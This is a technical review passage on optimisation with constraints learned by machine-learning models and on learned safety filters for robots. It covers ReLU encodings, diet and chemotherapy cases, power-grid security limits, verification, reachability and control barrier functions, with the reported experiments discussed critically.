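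The model must also be in a form the solver can handle, which takes more work for a neural network than for a linear regression or a decision tree. A limit on a linear regression's output is already a linear inequality. A decision tree sorts decisions into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each group is a region bounded by linear inequalities.

### One unit of a neural network as linear inequalities

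The networks in this field mostly consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, $g=w^\top x+b$, and outputs $h=\max(0,g)$. The output is therefore zero while $g$ is negative and equal to $g$ otherwise. A solver for linear problems cannot use the maximum directly, but it can use a variable $z$ that must be either 0 or 1. If $g$ always lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, the unit is equivalent to

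$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge g,\qquad h\le Uz,\qquad h\le g-L(1-z),\qquad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

When $z=1$, the last inequality becomes $h\le g$, which together with $h\ge g$ gives $h=g$. When $z=0$, the third inequality becomes $h\le0$, which together with $h\ge0$ gives $h=0$.

For example, a unit with $g=2x-3$ and an input $x$ between 0 and 4 has $L=-3$ and $U=5$. At $x=3$, $g$ is 3, and setting $z=0$ would require both $h\le0$ and $h\ge3$. The solver must therefore set $z=1$, which gives $h=3$. At $x=1$, $g$ is −1, and setting $z=1$ would require both $h\le-1$ and $h\ge0$, so the solver must set $z=0$, which gives $h=0$.

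If the bounds $L$ and $U$ are too tight, they can exclude valid decisions. With $U=2$ in this example, no value of $h$ would satisfy the inequalities at $x=3$, so the solver would wrongly discard that decision. Bounds that are too wide cause no errors but slow the search. Solvers begin by letting $z$ take fractional values. Fang and Serra point out that with $U=1000$, an output of 1 needs only $z=0.001$, which gives the solver almost no information about whether the unit is on or off.

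Repeating the inequalities for every unit reproduces the trained network exactly, so this step adds no error. But it adds one yes-or-no variable per unit, and in the worst case a solver has to explore $2^N$ combinations for $N$ units. Fang and Serra therefore recommend using modestly sized networks and removing the weakest connections after training. Their listed uses include offshore oil wells, chemical plants, power systems, and heating and cooling control.

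### Food baskets and chemotherapy

The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, needs food baskets that are nutritious, affordable and acceptable to the people who receive them. Planners can write down the nutritional requirements and the transport network, but it is harder to write a formula for whether people will like the food. Maragno and colleagues learned the acceptability limit from scored baskets instead, using Syria as their example. They trained models on 121,589 baskets, each described by the amounts of 25 foods and scored from 0 (inedible) to 1. A basket of mostly wheat scored 0.436, while one that also had chickpeas and meat scored 0.741. They then optimised for the cheapest basket with a predicted score of at least 0.5.

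The scores came from a formula based on suggestions by the agency's experts, not from Syrian families. Maragno and colleagues used the same formula to judge the optimised baskets, so they could calculate every basket's true score, which survey data would not have allowed. However, their tests therefore measure how well a model copies the formula. If families dislike something that the formula scores highly, the learned limit is wrong in a way these tests cannot detect.

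The other case uses real outcomes from 495 arms (groups of patients on the same treatment) of clinical trials for advanced gastric cancer between 1979 and 2012. The optimiser chose up to three drugs and their doses to maximise predicted survival while keeping the predicted rate of each of several severe side effects below a limit. Each limit was the rate that 60 per cent of the training arms had stayed within, rather than a medical standard.

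Maragno and colleagues trained the models on trials up to 2008 and generated regimens for patient groups in trials from 2009 to 2012. Nobody can know how those patients would have fared on a different regimen, so they trained a second set of models on all the data and used the average of their predictions as the truth. By that measure, the share of groups within the limit on overall toxicity rose from 84.7 per cent under the actual treatments to 94.1 per cent under the generated ones, and average survival rose from 10.9 months to 12.1.

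These figures are predictions, not results from patients who received the regimens. Both sets of models learned from overlapping records, so they may share errors. For example, if doctors gave the strongest doses only to the fittest patients, the records would make strong doses look safer than they are, and both sets of models could repeat that error. Maragno and colleagues assume that no such hidden factor exists. A clinical trial could test this assumption, and this line of work was originally meant to suggest regimens for new trials.

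The chemotherapy case also shows what happens when a limit is missing. When the researchers limited only the overall rate of severe side effects, predicted survival rose further, to 12.5 months, because the optimiser allowed more of the side effects that no longer had their own limits. Compared with the actual treatments, the share of groups within the limit for blood toxicity fell from 81.2 to 70.6 per cent, and the share within the limit for infection fell from 88.2 to 80.0 per cent.

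### Why an optimiser finds the model's errors

Suppose that a planner has 100 plans, each with a true risk of 6 against a limit of 5, so all of them should fail. A model predicts the risk of each plan with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. A plan passes wrongly only if the model underestimates its risk by at least 1, which is two standard deviations. The probability of this is 2.3 per cent for any one plan. The probability that at least one of the 100 passes is

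$$1-(1-0.0228)^{100}\approx 0.90 .$$

The model is unbiased, and an engineer who checked it on a few random plans would probably be satisfied. But an optimiser searches for plans that pass, and in this example the only ones it can find are those whose outcomes the model has predicted wrongly. On average, the lowest of the 100 predictions is about 4.75.

Real problems usually have good plans as well, but the optimiser may still choose a bad one. People impose limits where pursuing the goal would tend to break them. For example, cheaper food tends to be less appetising, and stronger drugs tend to be more toxic. A plan that passes the learned limit but breaks the real one therefore often scores better than any plan that meets the real limit. In practice, errors on similar plans are also correlated, so 100 plans offer fewer than 100 independent chances of a mistake, but a solver working with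 continuous quantities can search far more than 100 plans.

The food baskets show how large the effect can be. Maragno and colleagues solved the problem 100 times with different costs and compared each chosen basket's predicted score with its true score. The table gives the mean squared error for three of their six model types. The last column gives the error when the solver had to stay close to the training data, as explained below.

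| Model | Held-out baskets | Optimised baskets | Optimised baskets near the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |

The boosted trees' error of 0.250 means their predictions were typically wrong by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On held-out baskets, the same model was typically wrong by less than 0.08.

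Fang and Serra measured the same effect in an invented problem in which a firm divides an advertising budget among eight channels. They trained 1,900 neural networks to predict revenue, used a solver to find the budget that maximised each network's prediction, and calculated that budget's true revenue from a known formula. Predicted revenue was typically higher than true revenue, a difference earlier researchers had named optimisation bias. Larger networks with suitable pruning reduced the bias, though the solver took longer. More accurate networks generally led to better budgets, but the relationship was loose enough that Fang and Serra advise against judging a network by prediction error alone.

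A simple protection is to tighten the limit. In the example with 100 plans, lowering the threshold from 5 to about 4.36 reduces the chance that any plan wrongly passes from 90 to 5 per cent. The tighter threshold also rejects more good plans. A plan whose true risk is 4.5 would pass only 39 per cent of the time, down from 84 per cent. In practice nobody knows the error distribution this precisely, so methods such as that of Ovalle and colleagues estimate the necessary margin from data.

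Another protection is to use several models. If a second model made independent errors, requiring both to accept would also reduce the chance of a wrong pass in the example to about 5 per cent. Models trained on the same records share many errors, so the real benefit is smaller. Maragno and colleagues trained 25 decision trees on different random samples of the basket data. Requiring all 25 to accept a basket, instead of half, improved its true palatability by 11.3 per cent and raised costs by 2.5 per cent.

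### Staying near the data

Models are usually least reliable far from the records they were trained on. A validity domain is an extra constraint that keeps the solver within a region where the records support the model. The simplest is a box that keeps each quantity between its lowest and highest recorded values. A box can still allow combinations that don't appear in the records. For example, if past patients received up to 100 mg of drug A or drug B, but never more than 100 mg in total, the box allows 100 mg of each.

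The convex hull of the data excludes that combination, because it contains only weighted averages of the recorded decisions. Lindner and colleagues built their safe set the same way, but from demonstrations that were all safe. Here the records include failures, so a decision inside the hull may be unsafe. The hull only limits how far the model has to extrapolate.

In the food basket problem, the hull reduced the neural network's error at the optimised baskets to its level on held-out data. It also raised the average solving time from 15 to 28 seconds for the neural network and from half a second to a minute for the boosted trees.

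A hull may also contain large regions without data. If every past patient received either 100 mg of drug A alone or 100 mg of drug B alone, 50 mg of each lies in the hull, although no patient has taken the two together. Maragno and colleagues suggest dividing the data into clusters and requiring the decision to lie in the hull of one cluster. With 50 clusters of baskets, this raised the cost by less than 0.25 per cent on average and reduced solving time by 89 per cent.

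But the hull may also exclude good decisions just because nobody has made them before. This problem becomes severe when each decision involves a hundred or more quantities, because new points then almost never fall inside the hull of old ones. Maragno and colleagues therefore also allow decisions within a chosen distance of the hull. In a simplified basket problem, allowing small distances reduced the cost while the true score stayed near the required 0.5. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos, 2022) describes a softer alternative that adds a penalty to the objective, which grows with distance from the training data.

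Even inside the hull, a model's predictions can be too optimistic. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) addresses this by extending the hull to cover outcomes as well as decisions, so that a decision and its predicted outcome must jointly be a weighted average of recorded decisions and their real outcomes. Where possible, the extended hull also includes the objective value and uses only records that met the real constraints.

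They illustrate the idea with a learned objective. A planner wants the $x$ between 0 and 4 that makes $(x-1.75)^2$ smallest, but knows the function only at 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3, and fits a straight line through those four values. The best choice is 1.75, where the true value is 0. Working through the example gives these results:

| Validity domain | Chosen $x$ | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
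| None | 0 | −0.41 | 3.06 |
| Convex hull | 1 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Extended convex hull | 1.375 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Without a validity domain, the solver follows the line down to $x=0$, far from any data. The ordinary hull stops it at $x=1$, the edge of the data, but the line's prediction of 0.09 there is still too optimistic because the recorded value is 0.56. The extended hull therefore excludes that prediction, and the solver has to move to a point where the line fits the data better.

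Zhu and Burer compared the methods in 37,800 computer experiments on seven test functions. The extended hull gave a smaller prediction error at the chosen decision than the ordinary hull in over 60 per cent of cases. The most common single value for the difference between the two errors was zero, and in some experiments the extended hull did worse.

The extended hull can reduce solution quality. In one of Zhu and Burer's examples, a company sets the prices of two competing products to maximise revenue, subject to a cap on total demand. The demand model is learned from 1,000 random pairs of prices. With the extended hull, the typical violation of the cap was 0.11 times as large as with the box, but the reported revenue was 10.81 times as far from the true optimum. The ordinary hull barely changed the violation, probably because 1,000 random price pairs nearly fill the box. Zhu and Burer argue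 that the trade is worthwhile because a solution that breaks the real limit cannot be truly optimal. That is reasonable for a safety limit, but a company that could tolerate small violations might choose differently.

With real data, it is harder to tell how much is lost by imposing a validity domain. Zhu and Burer also used a solver to set avocado prices and supplies for eight regions of the United States, with a model of demand trained on sales from 2015 to 2022. With prices capped at $2.00 and no validity domain, the solver chose $2.00 in seven of the regions, although the average recorded price was $1.14. The predicted weekly profit was $45.84 million without a validity domain, $39.51 million with the box, $38.02 million with the hull and $32.54 million with the extended hull. For comparison, average revenue in an off-peak week had been $31.10 million.

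Nobody charged the proposed prices, so we can't tell how much of the $13.30 million difference between the highest and lowest predictions would have been real profit and how much was model error. A validity domain also depends on the old records still applying, and they may not in a market where buyers change how they respond.

### Security limits for a power grid

Grid operators regularly solve an optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading equipment. They also want the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single component (the N-1 rule), and oscillations to die away quickly enough after a minor disturbance (small-signal stability). Including the equations of the grid's dynamics for every possible outage would make the optimisation too hard to solve.

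In *Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, Murzakhanov, Venzke and colleagues (2020) replace those equations with a learned boundary. They used the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test grid with 14 connection points, 5 generators and 20 lines. For each of many combinations of generator output and voltage, they simulated the intact grid and the loss of each of 18 lines. They labelled a combination secure only if every case met the limits on voltage, line loading and generation, and every oscillation had a damping ratio of at least 3 per cent. At that minimum, each swing is about 17 per cent smaller than the one before.

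Most random combinations were insecure, so the researchers sampled more heavily around the secure ones. This gave them 45,000 labelled points, half of them secure. They trained a network with 150 ReLU units on 80 per cent of the points, and it classified 99 per cent of the rest correctly.

The network has two outputs, $q_1$ for secure and $q_2$ for insecure, and predicts whichever class has the larger output. The optimisation problem is then

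$$\min_{p,v}\ \text{cost}(p)\quad\text{subject to generator limits, power balance and}\quad q_1(p,v)\ge q_2(p,v)+m,$$

where $p$ and $v$ are the generators' outputs and voltages. The ReLU inequalities represent the network inside the problem, and the margin $m$ makes the test stricter. Power losses in the lines are nonlinear, so the method approximates them with a linear formula, solves, updates the formula, and repeats until the losses settle. This took seven rounds on average.

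Murzakhanov and colleagues solved the problem for 125 random sets of generator costs and checked each solution with the full simulation:

| Method | Average generation cost | Secure solutions out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal power flow | $2,425.94 | 44 |
| With the N-1 rule | $2,565.13 | 44 |
| With the learned limit, $m=0$ | $2,942.83 | 66 |
| With the learned limit, $m=7$ | $2,949.78 | 105 |
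| With the learned limit, $m=8$ | $2,950.76 | 125 |

A network that was 99 per cent accurate on test data let through an insecure solution in 59 of 125 cases. The test data were spread across the space of generator settings, but the solver chose the cheapest settings that passed, which tend to lie on the learned boundary, where small errors matter most. The learned limit still did better than the conventional methods, which ignored small-signal stability.

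Raising the margin from $m=0$ to $m=8$ made all 125 solutions secure and increased the average generation cost by only 0.27 per cent, which suggests that most of the insecure solutions were only just outside the true boundary. However, the researchers appear to have chosen $m=8$ by looking at the same 125 cases, so the result doesn't show how the margin would perform on new ones. Even 125 successes on new cases would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The cases also differed only in the cost of generation, so they do not test other levels of demand.

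The same simulation was used to label the training points and check the solutions, so the results measure how well the network reproduces the simulation, not the sim-to-real gap. The simulation was also less strict than the usual security requirement. Murzakhanov and colleagues raised the line limits by 30 per cent and the limits on reactive power (the part of the power flow that supports voltage) by 25 per cent to make the problem solvable. They also left out two line outages. This is acceptable for demonstrating a method, but a network trained on these labels would misstate the security of a grid that had to meet the original limits.

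### What formal verification proves

A test set covers a finite number of points, and an optimiser may find an error between them. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, use the ReLU inequalities to check every point in a region at once. They start from a setting $x_{\text{ref}}$ that the network classifies as secure and ask a solver for the nearby setting that comes closest to being classified as insecure:

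$$\min_x\ q_1(x)-q_2(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x_j-x_{\text{ref},j}|\le\delta\ \text{ for every input } j .$$

If the minimum is positive and the solver has proved that no lower value exists, the network is guaranteed to classify every setting in that region as secure, not just the settings that were sampled.

The proof shows how the network classifies operating points, not whether the grid is secure at those points. Suppose that a line can safely carry 100 MW but the network has learned a limit of 110 MW. Verification of the range from 95 to 105 MW would succeed because the network classifies all of it as secure, even though the grid is insecure above 100 MW. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis describe the operator as already knowing that the grid is safe within a distance $\delta$ of the reference setting. The proof then shows that the network's classification matches this knowledge throughout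 the region, but the knowledge must come from another source.

If the minimum isn't positive, the solver has found a setting where the network's classification changes or is tied. That may be a mistake, or it may be correct because the real security boundary runs through the region. The engineer has to simulate the new setting to find out. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis add the mistakes they find to the training data and retrain the network, and they report that this improved accuracy and robustness on a 9-bus test system.

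Verification is useful before optimisation because a solver searching for the best settings can select points in the small misclassified regions that verification is designed to find. But retraining on simulated labels cannot correct an error in the simulator.

All these grid results come from simulated test systems, so they do not show how a learned security limit performs on a grid in service. The largest system, used by Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, had 162 buses. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers also rarely train or test safe reinforcement learning controllers on real equipment, and that the exceptions are mainly low-risk applications such as managing energy in buildings. For power grids, researchers mostly use simulations because mistakes on a real grid could be dangerous.

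## Learning safety filters that check each action

A robot often follows a policy that nobody has verified, so engineers may place a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter has to keep the robot out of the whole danger region, which includes the forbidden states and every state from which the robot can no longer avoid them. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 50 km/h is in the danger region because no action can prevent the crash.

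### The safety value function

A safety value function gives the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The margin $m(s)$ is positive while state $s$ meets the constraint and negative once it breaks it. For a robot, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. If $f(s,u)$ is the state that follows when the system takes action $u$ in state $s$, the value function satisfies

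$$V(s)=\min\Big\{m(s),\ \max_u V\big(f(s,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best value reachable at the next step. If a car has 6 m of clearance but its best available action leads to a state with a value of −2, the current state's value is also −2. The states with $V(s)\ge0$ form the largest set in which the system can stay safe indefinitely, provided that $f$ is correct. This method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

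For a system with only a few variables, the equation can be solved on a grid by starting from the margin at each point and repeating the update until the values stop changing. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) used a grid of 300,000 points for a ground robot with two coordinates and a heading, and 2.56 million points for a flying robot with two coordinates and two velocities. Each extra variable multiplies the number of points, so grids become impractical beyond about five or six variables.

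Reinforcement learning can approximate the value function for larger systems. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, train a network $Q(s,u)$ to estimate the value of taking action $u$ and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Each update moves the estimate towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,m(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{m(s),\ \max_{u'}Q(s',u')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, but this update takes a minimum, so good moments cannot offset a violation. The discount factor $\gamma$ helps the updates settle on one answer, but it also mixes in the present margin. For the car with 6 m of clearance, $\gamma=0.9$ gives −1.2, which still has the right sign. With $\gamma=0.7$ the result is +0.4, which would wrongly mark the car as safe, so $\gamma$ has to be close to 1.

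The simplest filter built on $Q$ is a switch. It allows the proposed action if $Q(s,u)$ is above a small threshold and otherwise replaces it with the action of a fallback policy, which always chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Because the threshold is small, the filter intervenes only at the last moment, and it then overrides the task policy completely.

### Control barrier functions

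A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in the states the filter should preserve and negative in every forbidden state. Some available action must always satisfy

$$\dot h(s,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(s)\big),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The system may approach the boundary quickly while $h$ is large, but must slow its approach as $h$ shrinks. At $h=0$ it may not go any further. With the common choice $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$, the condition guarantees that $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\kappa t}$, so $h$ never becomes negative.

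The filter takes the action $u_{\text{nom}}$ that the policy proposes and solves

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(s)\big).$$

The filter passes a proposed action unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does. For many robots, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the action, so a small computer can find the closest action hundreds of times a second.

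A suitable $h$ is hard to find. An exact safety value function is a natural candidate, because inside the safe set some action always keeps it from falling. It also preserves the largest possible safe set, whereas a barrier designed by hand usually excludes some safe states. Derajić notes that the argument fails where the value function has a kink and therefore no derivative.

### A braking example

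For a robot driving straight at a wall, the value function has a simple formula. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the strongest braking available, the robot needs $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose that the robot is 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s and the filter assumes braking of 4 m/s². The stopping distance is 64/8 = 8 m, so $h=2$ and the state passes as safe. If the robot brakes at a rate $b$, then $\dot h=-v(1-b/a)$, and the barrier condition becomes

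$$b\ \ge\ a\Big(1-\frac{\kappa h}{v}\Big).$$

With $\kappa=2$ per second, the robot must brake at at least 2 m/s². If the policy proposes braking at 3 m/s², the filter lets it through. If the policy proposes holding its speed, the filter changes this to braking at 2 m/s². A switching filter with a threshold near zero would let the robot hold its speed until it was about 8 m from the wall and then make it brake as hard as possible.

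If the real brakes decelerate the robot at only 3 m/s², perhaps because the floor is wet, it needs 64/6 = 10.7 m to stop. It has only 10 m, so a collision is already inevitable when the filter calculates that there are 2 m to spare.

| Full braking starts at | Assumed result, 4 m/s² | Real result, 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m from the wall | Stops 2 m short | Hits the wall at 2 m/s |
| 8 m from the wall | Stops just at the wall | Hits the wall at 4 m/s |

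The rule against hitting the wall was given and correct, so the failure comes entirely from the assumed dynamics. The filter's calculation shows no problem at 10 m because it uses the same wrong braking figure to judge the state and to choose the correction. The error shows only once the robot brakes fully, when it is too late to avoid the wall. If the assumed braking were right, $h$ would stay constant during full braking, but with the real brakes it falls at a rate of $v/4$, initially 2 metres per second.

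A buffer could absorb the error, but the size needed depends on speed. The two stopping distances differ by $v^2/24$, which is 2.7 m at 8 m/s but only 4 cm at 1 m/s. A fixed buffer of half a metre would be enough up to about 3.5 m/s.

### A learned correction on two real robots

In the braking example, $h$ is the distance to the obstacle minus a correction for the dynamics. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, build this structure into a learned filter for robots that discover obstacles as they move:

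$$\hat h(s\mid o)=d(s\mid o)-\hat r(s\mid o),\qquad \hat r\ge0 .$$

Here $o$ is the robot's current map of its surroundings. The distance $d$ comes directly from the map, and a network learns only the correction $\hat r$. Because $\hat r$ cannot be negative, no training error can make the filter treat the inside of a mapped obstacle as safe. The network can still underestimate the correction, which amounts to assuming the brakes are stronger than they are.

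For the ground robot, Derajić and colleagues collected 2,500 maps from a simulated warehouse, each covering 6 by 6 metres, and expanded the set to 20,000 by flipping and rotating them. They computed the value function for every map on a grid, which took a little over an hour, and trained the network to reproduce the results. A large network processes each new map and sets the 3,601 parameters of a small one, which the filter can evaluate 200 times a second.

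The ground robot was a delivery platform that moved at a constant 1 m/s and couldn't brake. Its limited turning rate meant that its tightest turn had a radius of 2 m, so it had to start turning well before an obstacle. Derajić and colleagues ran ten trials per method with randomly placed obstacles. They used the filter trained in simulation on the real robot without adjusting it.

| Method | Successful trials out of 10 |
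|---|---|
| Planner using distance to obstacles | 2 |
| Planner with a distance-based barrier | 4 |
| Planner with a learned safe set at the end of each plan | 7 |
| First planner followed by ORN-CBF | 10 |
| First planner followed by a filter that learns all of $h$ | 10 |

With the filter, the simplest planner succeeded ten times, up from two. Both learned filters succeeded every time, so these trials show no benefit from learning only the correction. Ten trials are too few to establish a low failure rate.

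The second robot was a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter with four laser distance sensors. It rotated continuously so that the four beams could build a map, which it updated ten times a second, while a separate computer ran the filter. In simulation, the same filter had succeeded in 91.5 per cent of 200 scenarios, compared with 58.5 per cent for a hand-tuned barrier. With obstacle sizes it had not been trained on, the filter succeeded in 90.5 per cent, while the hand-tuned barrier fell to 45 per cent. The real Crazyflie avoided its obstacles, but Derajić calls the flight a demonstration rather than a statistical comparison.

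In one of the ground-robot trials, the barrier value occasionally dipped just below zero before the filter brought it back above zero. Derajić and colleagues attributed the dips to sensor noise and differences between the model and the robot, and reported that a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented a collision. Derajić was later more cautious about the cause, and noted that while the value is negative, the robot is outside the predicted safe set, where no guarantee applies. A small buffer may be enough at 1 m/s, but the braking example shows why it might fail at a higher speed.

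The filter also depends on seeing obstacles in time. Derajić estimates that a flat wall appeared on the ground robot's map about a metre before the robot had to start turning to avoid it. The robot needs more room to avoid an inner corner between two shelves, which could use up that metre. For moving obstacles, Derajić trains another filter by treating each obstacle as an opponent that makes the worst possible move within assumed limits. This filter can fail if a person turns faster than those limits allow, or if the robot's brakes are weak.

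### What regression leaves unproved

ORN-CBF learns by regression, adjusting the network until its outputs are close, on average, to the grid values. Derajić explains that a good fit does not prove the result is a valid barrier function.

One reason is that the filter depends on the sign of $h$, and near the boundary a small error can change it. If the true value is −5 cm and the network's estimate is 10 cm too high, the filter treats a state in the danger region as safe. The filter also depends on how $h$ changes from one state to the next, which regression on values does not check directly. Suppose a learned version of the braking formula has an error that follows a sine wave, never exceeding 1 cm and repeating every 5 cm of distance. The true slope of $h$ with respect to distance is 1, but the slope of the error ranges from −1.26 to 1.26. In some places the learned slope is therefore negative,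 and the filter would calculate that backing away from the wall makes the robot less safe.

Regression also doesn't prove that the robot always has an action that meets the barrier condition. When no such action exists, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Derajić's filters therefore solve a relaxed version that allows violations of the condition but penalises them heavily, so the robot always receives a command. The guarantee holds only while the violation is zero.

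Formal verification could in principle answer these questions for a particular network but, as with the learned grid limits, it could not show whether the training values were right for the real machine.

### Learning failure from images

ORN-CBF relies on a given measure of distance to an obstacle, but no formula gives a robot arm's distance from spilling a bag of sweets. A latent filter learns what counts as failure, together with the dynamics, from recordings of the robot:

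1. Train a world model, which compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how actions will change it.
2. Have people label the recorded images as failures or not, for instance by whether there are sweets on the table.
3. Use the labels to train a margin function that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures.
4. Learn $Q$ and a fallback policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

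The failure condition is thus a learned constraint. According to Nakamura and colleagues, earlier latent filters used an ordinary classifier as the margin function and switched to the fallback policy when necessary. A classifier's output jumps at the edge of failure and is nearly flat elsewhere, so almost all actions look equally safe until just before a spill. A barrier filter can't use this output to find a slightly safer action.

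Their method, LatentCBF, adds a training penalty that makes the margin change gradually between safe and failed examples. It needs no extra labels. In a simulated driving task, the penalty reduced the largest jump in the margin within a run from an average of 1.2 to 0.17. Nakamura and colleagues also prove that

$$L_V\ \le\ L_m\cdot\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\},$$

where $L_V$ and $L_m$ are the steepest slopes of the value and margin functions, and $L_f$ is the most by which the distance between two nearby states can grow in one step. They take this to show that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin. But the formula is an upper bound, so it shows that a smooth margin is sufficient, not that it is necessary. It also requires $\gamma L_f<1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, nearby states may move apart by at most about 1 per cent per step, and even a simple model of position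 and speed with steps of a tenth of a second exceeds that. The experiments are therefore stronger support for the method than the theorem is.

LatentCBF also changes the data used to train $Q$ by taking half of the training runs from a task policy. A cautious fallback policy may never grasp the bag, so a network trained only on that policy's actions learns little about the actions that the task policy will propose.

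Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm that had to lift an opened bag of sweets without spilling any. Its task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. The researchers chose three starting positions: one where the policy consistently spilled, one where it was consistently safe, and one where its behaviour varied. They ran 20 trials of each method from each position.

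| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter without the smoothing penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Every filter prevented all the spills, but with the switching filter the arm stalled instead. LatentCBF guided the arm to a safer grasp and succeeded in all 20 trials from the position where the unfiltered policy always spilled. From the position where behaviour varied, it succeeded in 40 per cent of trials and stalled in the rest. Nakamura and colleagues explain that its corrections sometimes pushed the arm into situations that the task policy had not learned to handle.

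These trials counted real spills, so they tested the learned failure condition and the learned dynamics together. They covered only one task, with deliberately chosen starting positions. The method also assumes failures are visible in the images. If a fragile item broke inside a closed bag, nobody could label the failure, and the filter could not learn to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues say the method's reliance on learned components rules out a formal safety guarantee.

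### Building the filter from forward simulation

If the brakes or the task change, a learned filter usually needs retraining. *Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing the barrier value while the robot operates. For each of several candidate actions, the filter simulates the robot taking that action for one step and then following a simple backup policy, such as braking fully. The smallest margin in each simulated run is that candidate's barrier value. The filter compares the candidates' values, estimates the results of actions between them, and looks for an acceptable action close to the proposed one. As the barrier value approaches zero, the filter blends in more of the backup action, until only the backup action remains.

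The simulator can be a physics engine or a learned world model, and the filter needs only its predictions, not its derivatives. If the brakes weaken, changing the simulator's braking rate from 4 to 3 m/s² corrects the filter immediately, but someone has to notice the weaker brakes first.

The simulation must also run long enough. If the same robot is 7 m from the wall and moving at 8 m/s, with good brakes (4 m/s²), it needs 8 m to stop, so it will crash. A simulation that covers only the first second shows it travelling 6 m and still 1 m clear of the wall. The guarantee that Knoedler and colleagues prove applies only to the predictive model without disturbances, and only at the sampled moments within the simulated period.

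Knoedler and colleagues tested Sim2CBF on a simulated Franka arm that could knock over a box with a mass between 1.3 and 1.7 kg. The filter simulated both extremes, and the arm avoided toppling the box in 92 per cent of 50 trials. They also tested whether the filter could stop a person from using a real xArm 7 to push over a cereal box. Each decision used 50 simulations for the current state and 50 for each of nine candidate actions, and took 45 milliseconds on average. The filter corrected the arm in the trials shown, but they report no success rate. The box's size and weight were known, so the trials did not test how well the filter works when its model of the box is wrong.

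Another simulated test compared Sim2CBF with a learned barrier filter when the surroundings changed. The learned filter got a car safely past the two obstacles it had been trained on in every run, while Sim2CBF did so in 95 per cent of runs. The researchers then replaced the obstacles with a single central one and retrained the world model and the failure detector, but not the learned filter. The learned filter's success rate fell to 11 per cent, while Sim2CBF achieved 94 per cent. Simulation is therefore the safer choice where conditions change often, but a learned filter may do better where they are stable.

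### Keeping the filter or removing it after training

All these filters keep working after the robot enters service, but *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter only while the policy trains in simulation. The filter corrects each unsafe action the policy proposes, and the policy loses reward in proportion to how unsafe the proposal was and how much the filter changed it. The policy should learn to propose safe actions by itself, and the engineers then remove the filter.

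Yang and colleagues argue that a permanent filter uses computing time at every step and depends on estimates of the robot's position and motion, which are noisy on a walking humanoid. A policy that doesn't account for its filter may also behave too conservatively. They expect a policy trained on noisy observations to handle the noise better, because it learns directly which actions are safe given its sensor readings.

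Their own results also support keeping the filter. They trained policies to steer a simulated point robot around obstacles and tested each in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Used in training | Filter kept | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
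| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

For the policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. A policy trained with the filter but no safety reward did worse once the filter was removed than a policy that had never had a filter, probably because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Training with the filter added little to the final policy, since the safety reward alone gave a success rate of 91.9 per cent. It helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Without a filter, the success rate was then 91.7 per cent after training with both and 87.6 per cent after training with the reward alone.

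A filter that stays in place can also catch mistakes in situations that training did not cover, and engineers can correct its limit without retraining the policy. The filter that Yang and colleagues use needs little computing time, because a single short formula gives the corrected action. Noise is a more serious problem, since a filter with a wrong estimate of the robot's position may intervene too late or when there is no danger. A filter can also stop the robot from finishing its task, as happened when the Franka arm stalled.

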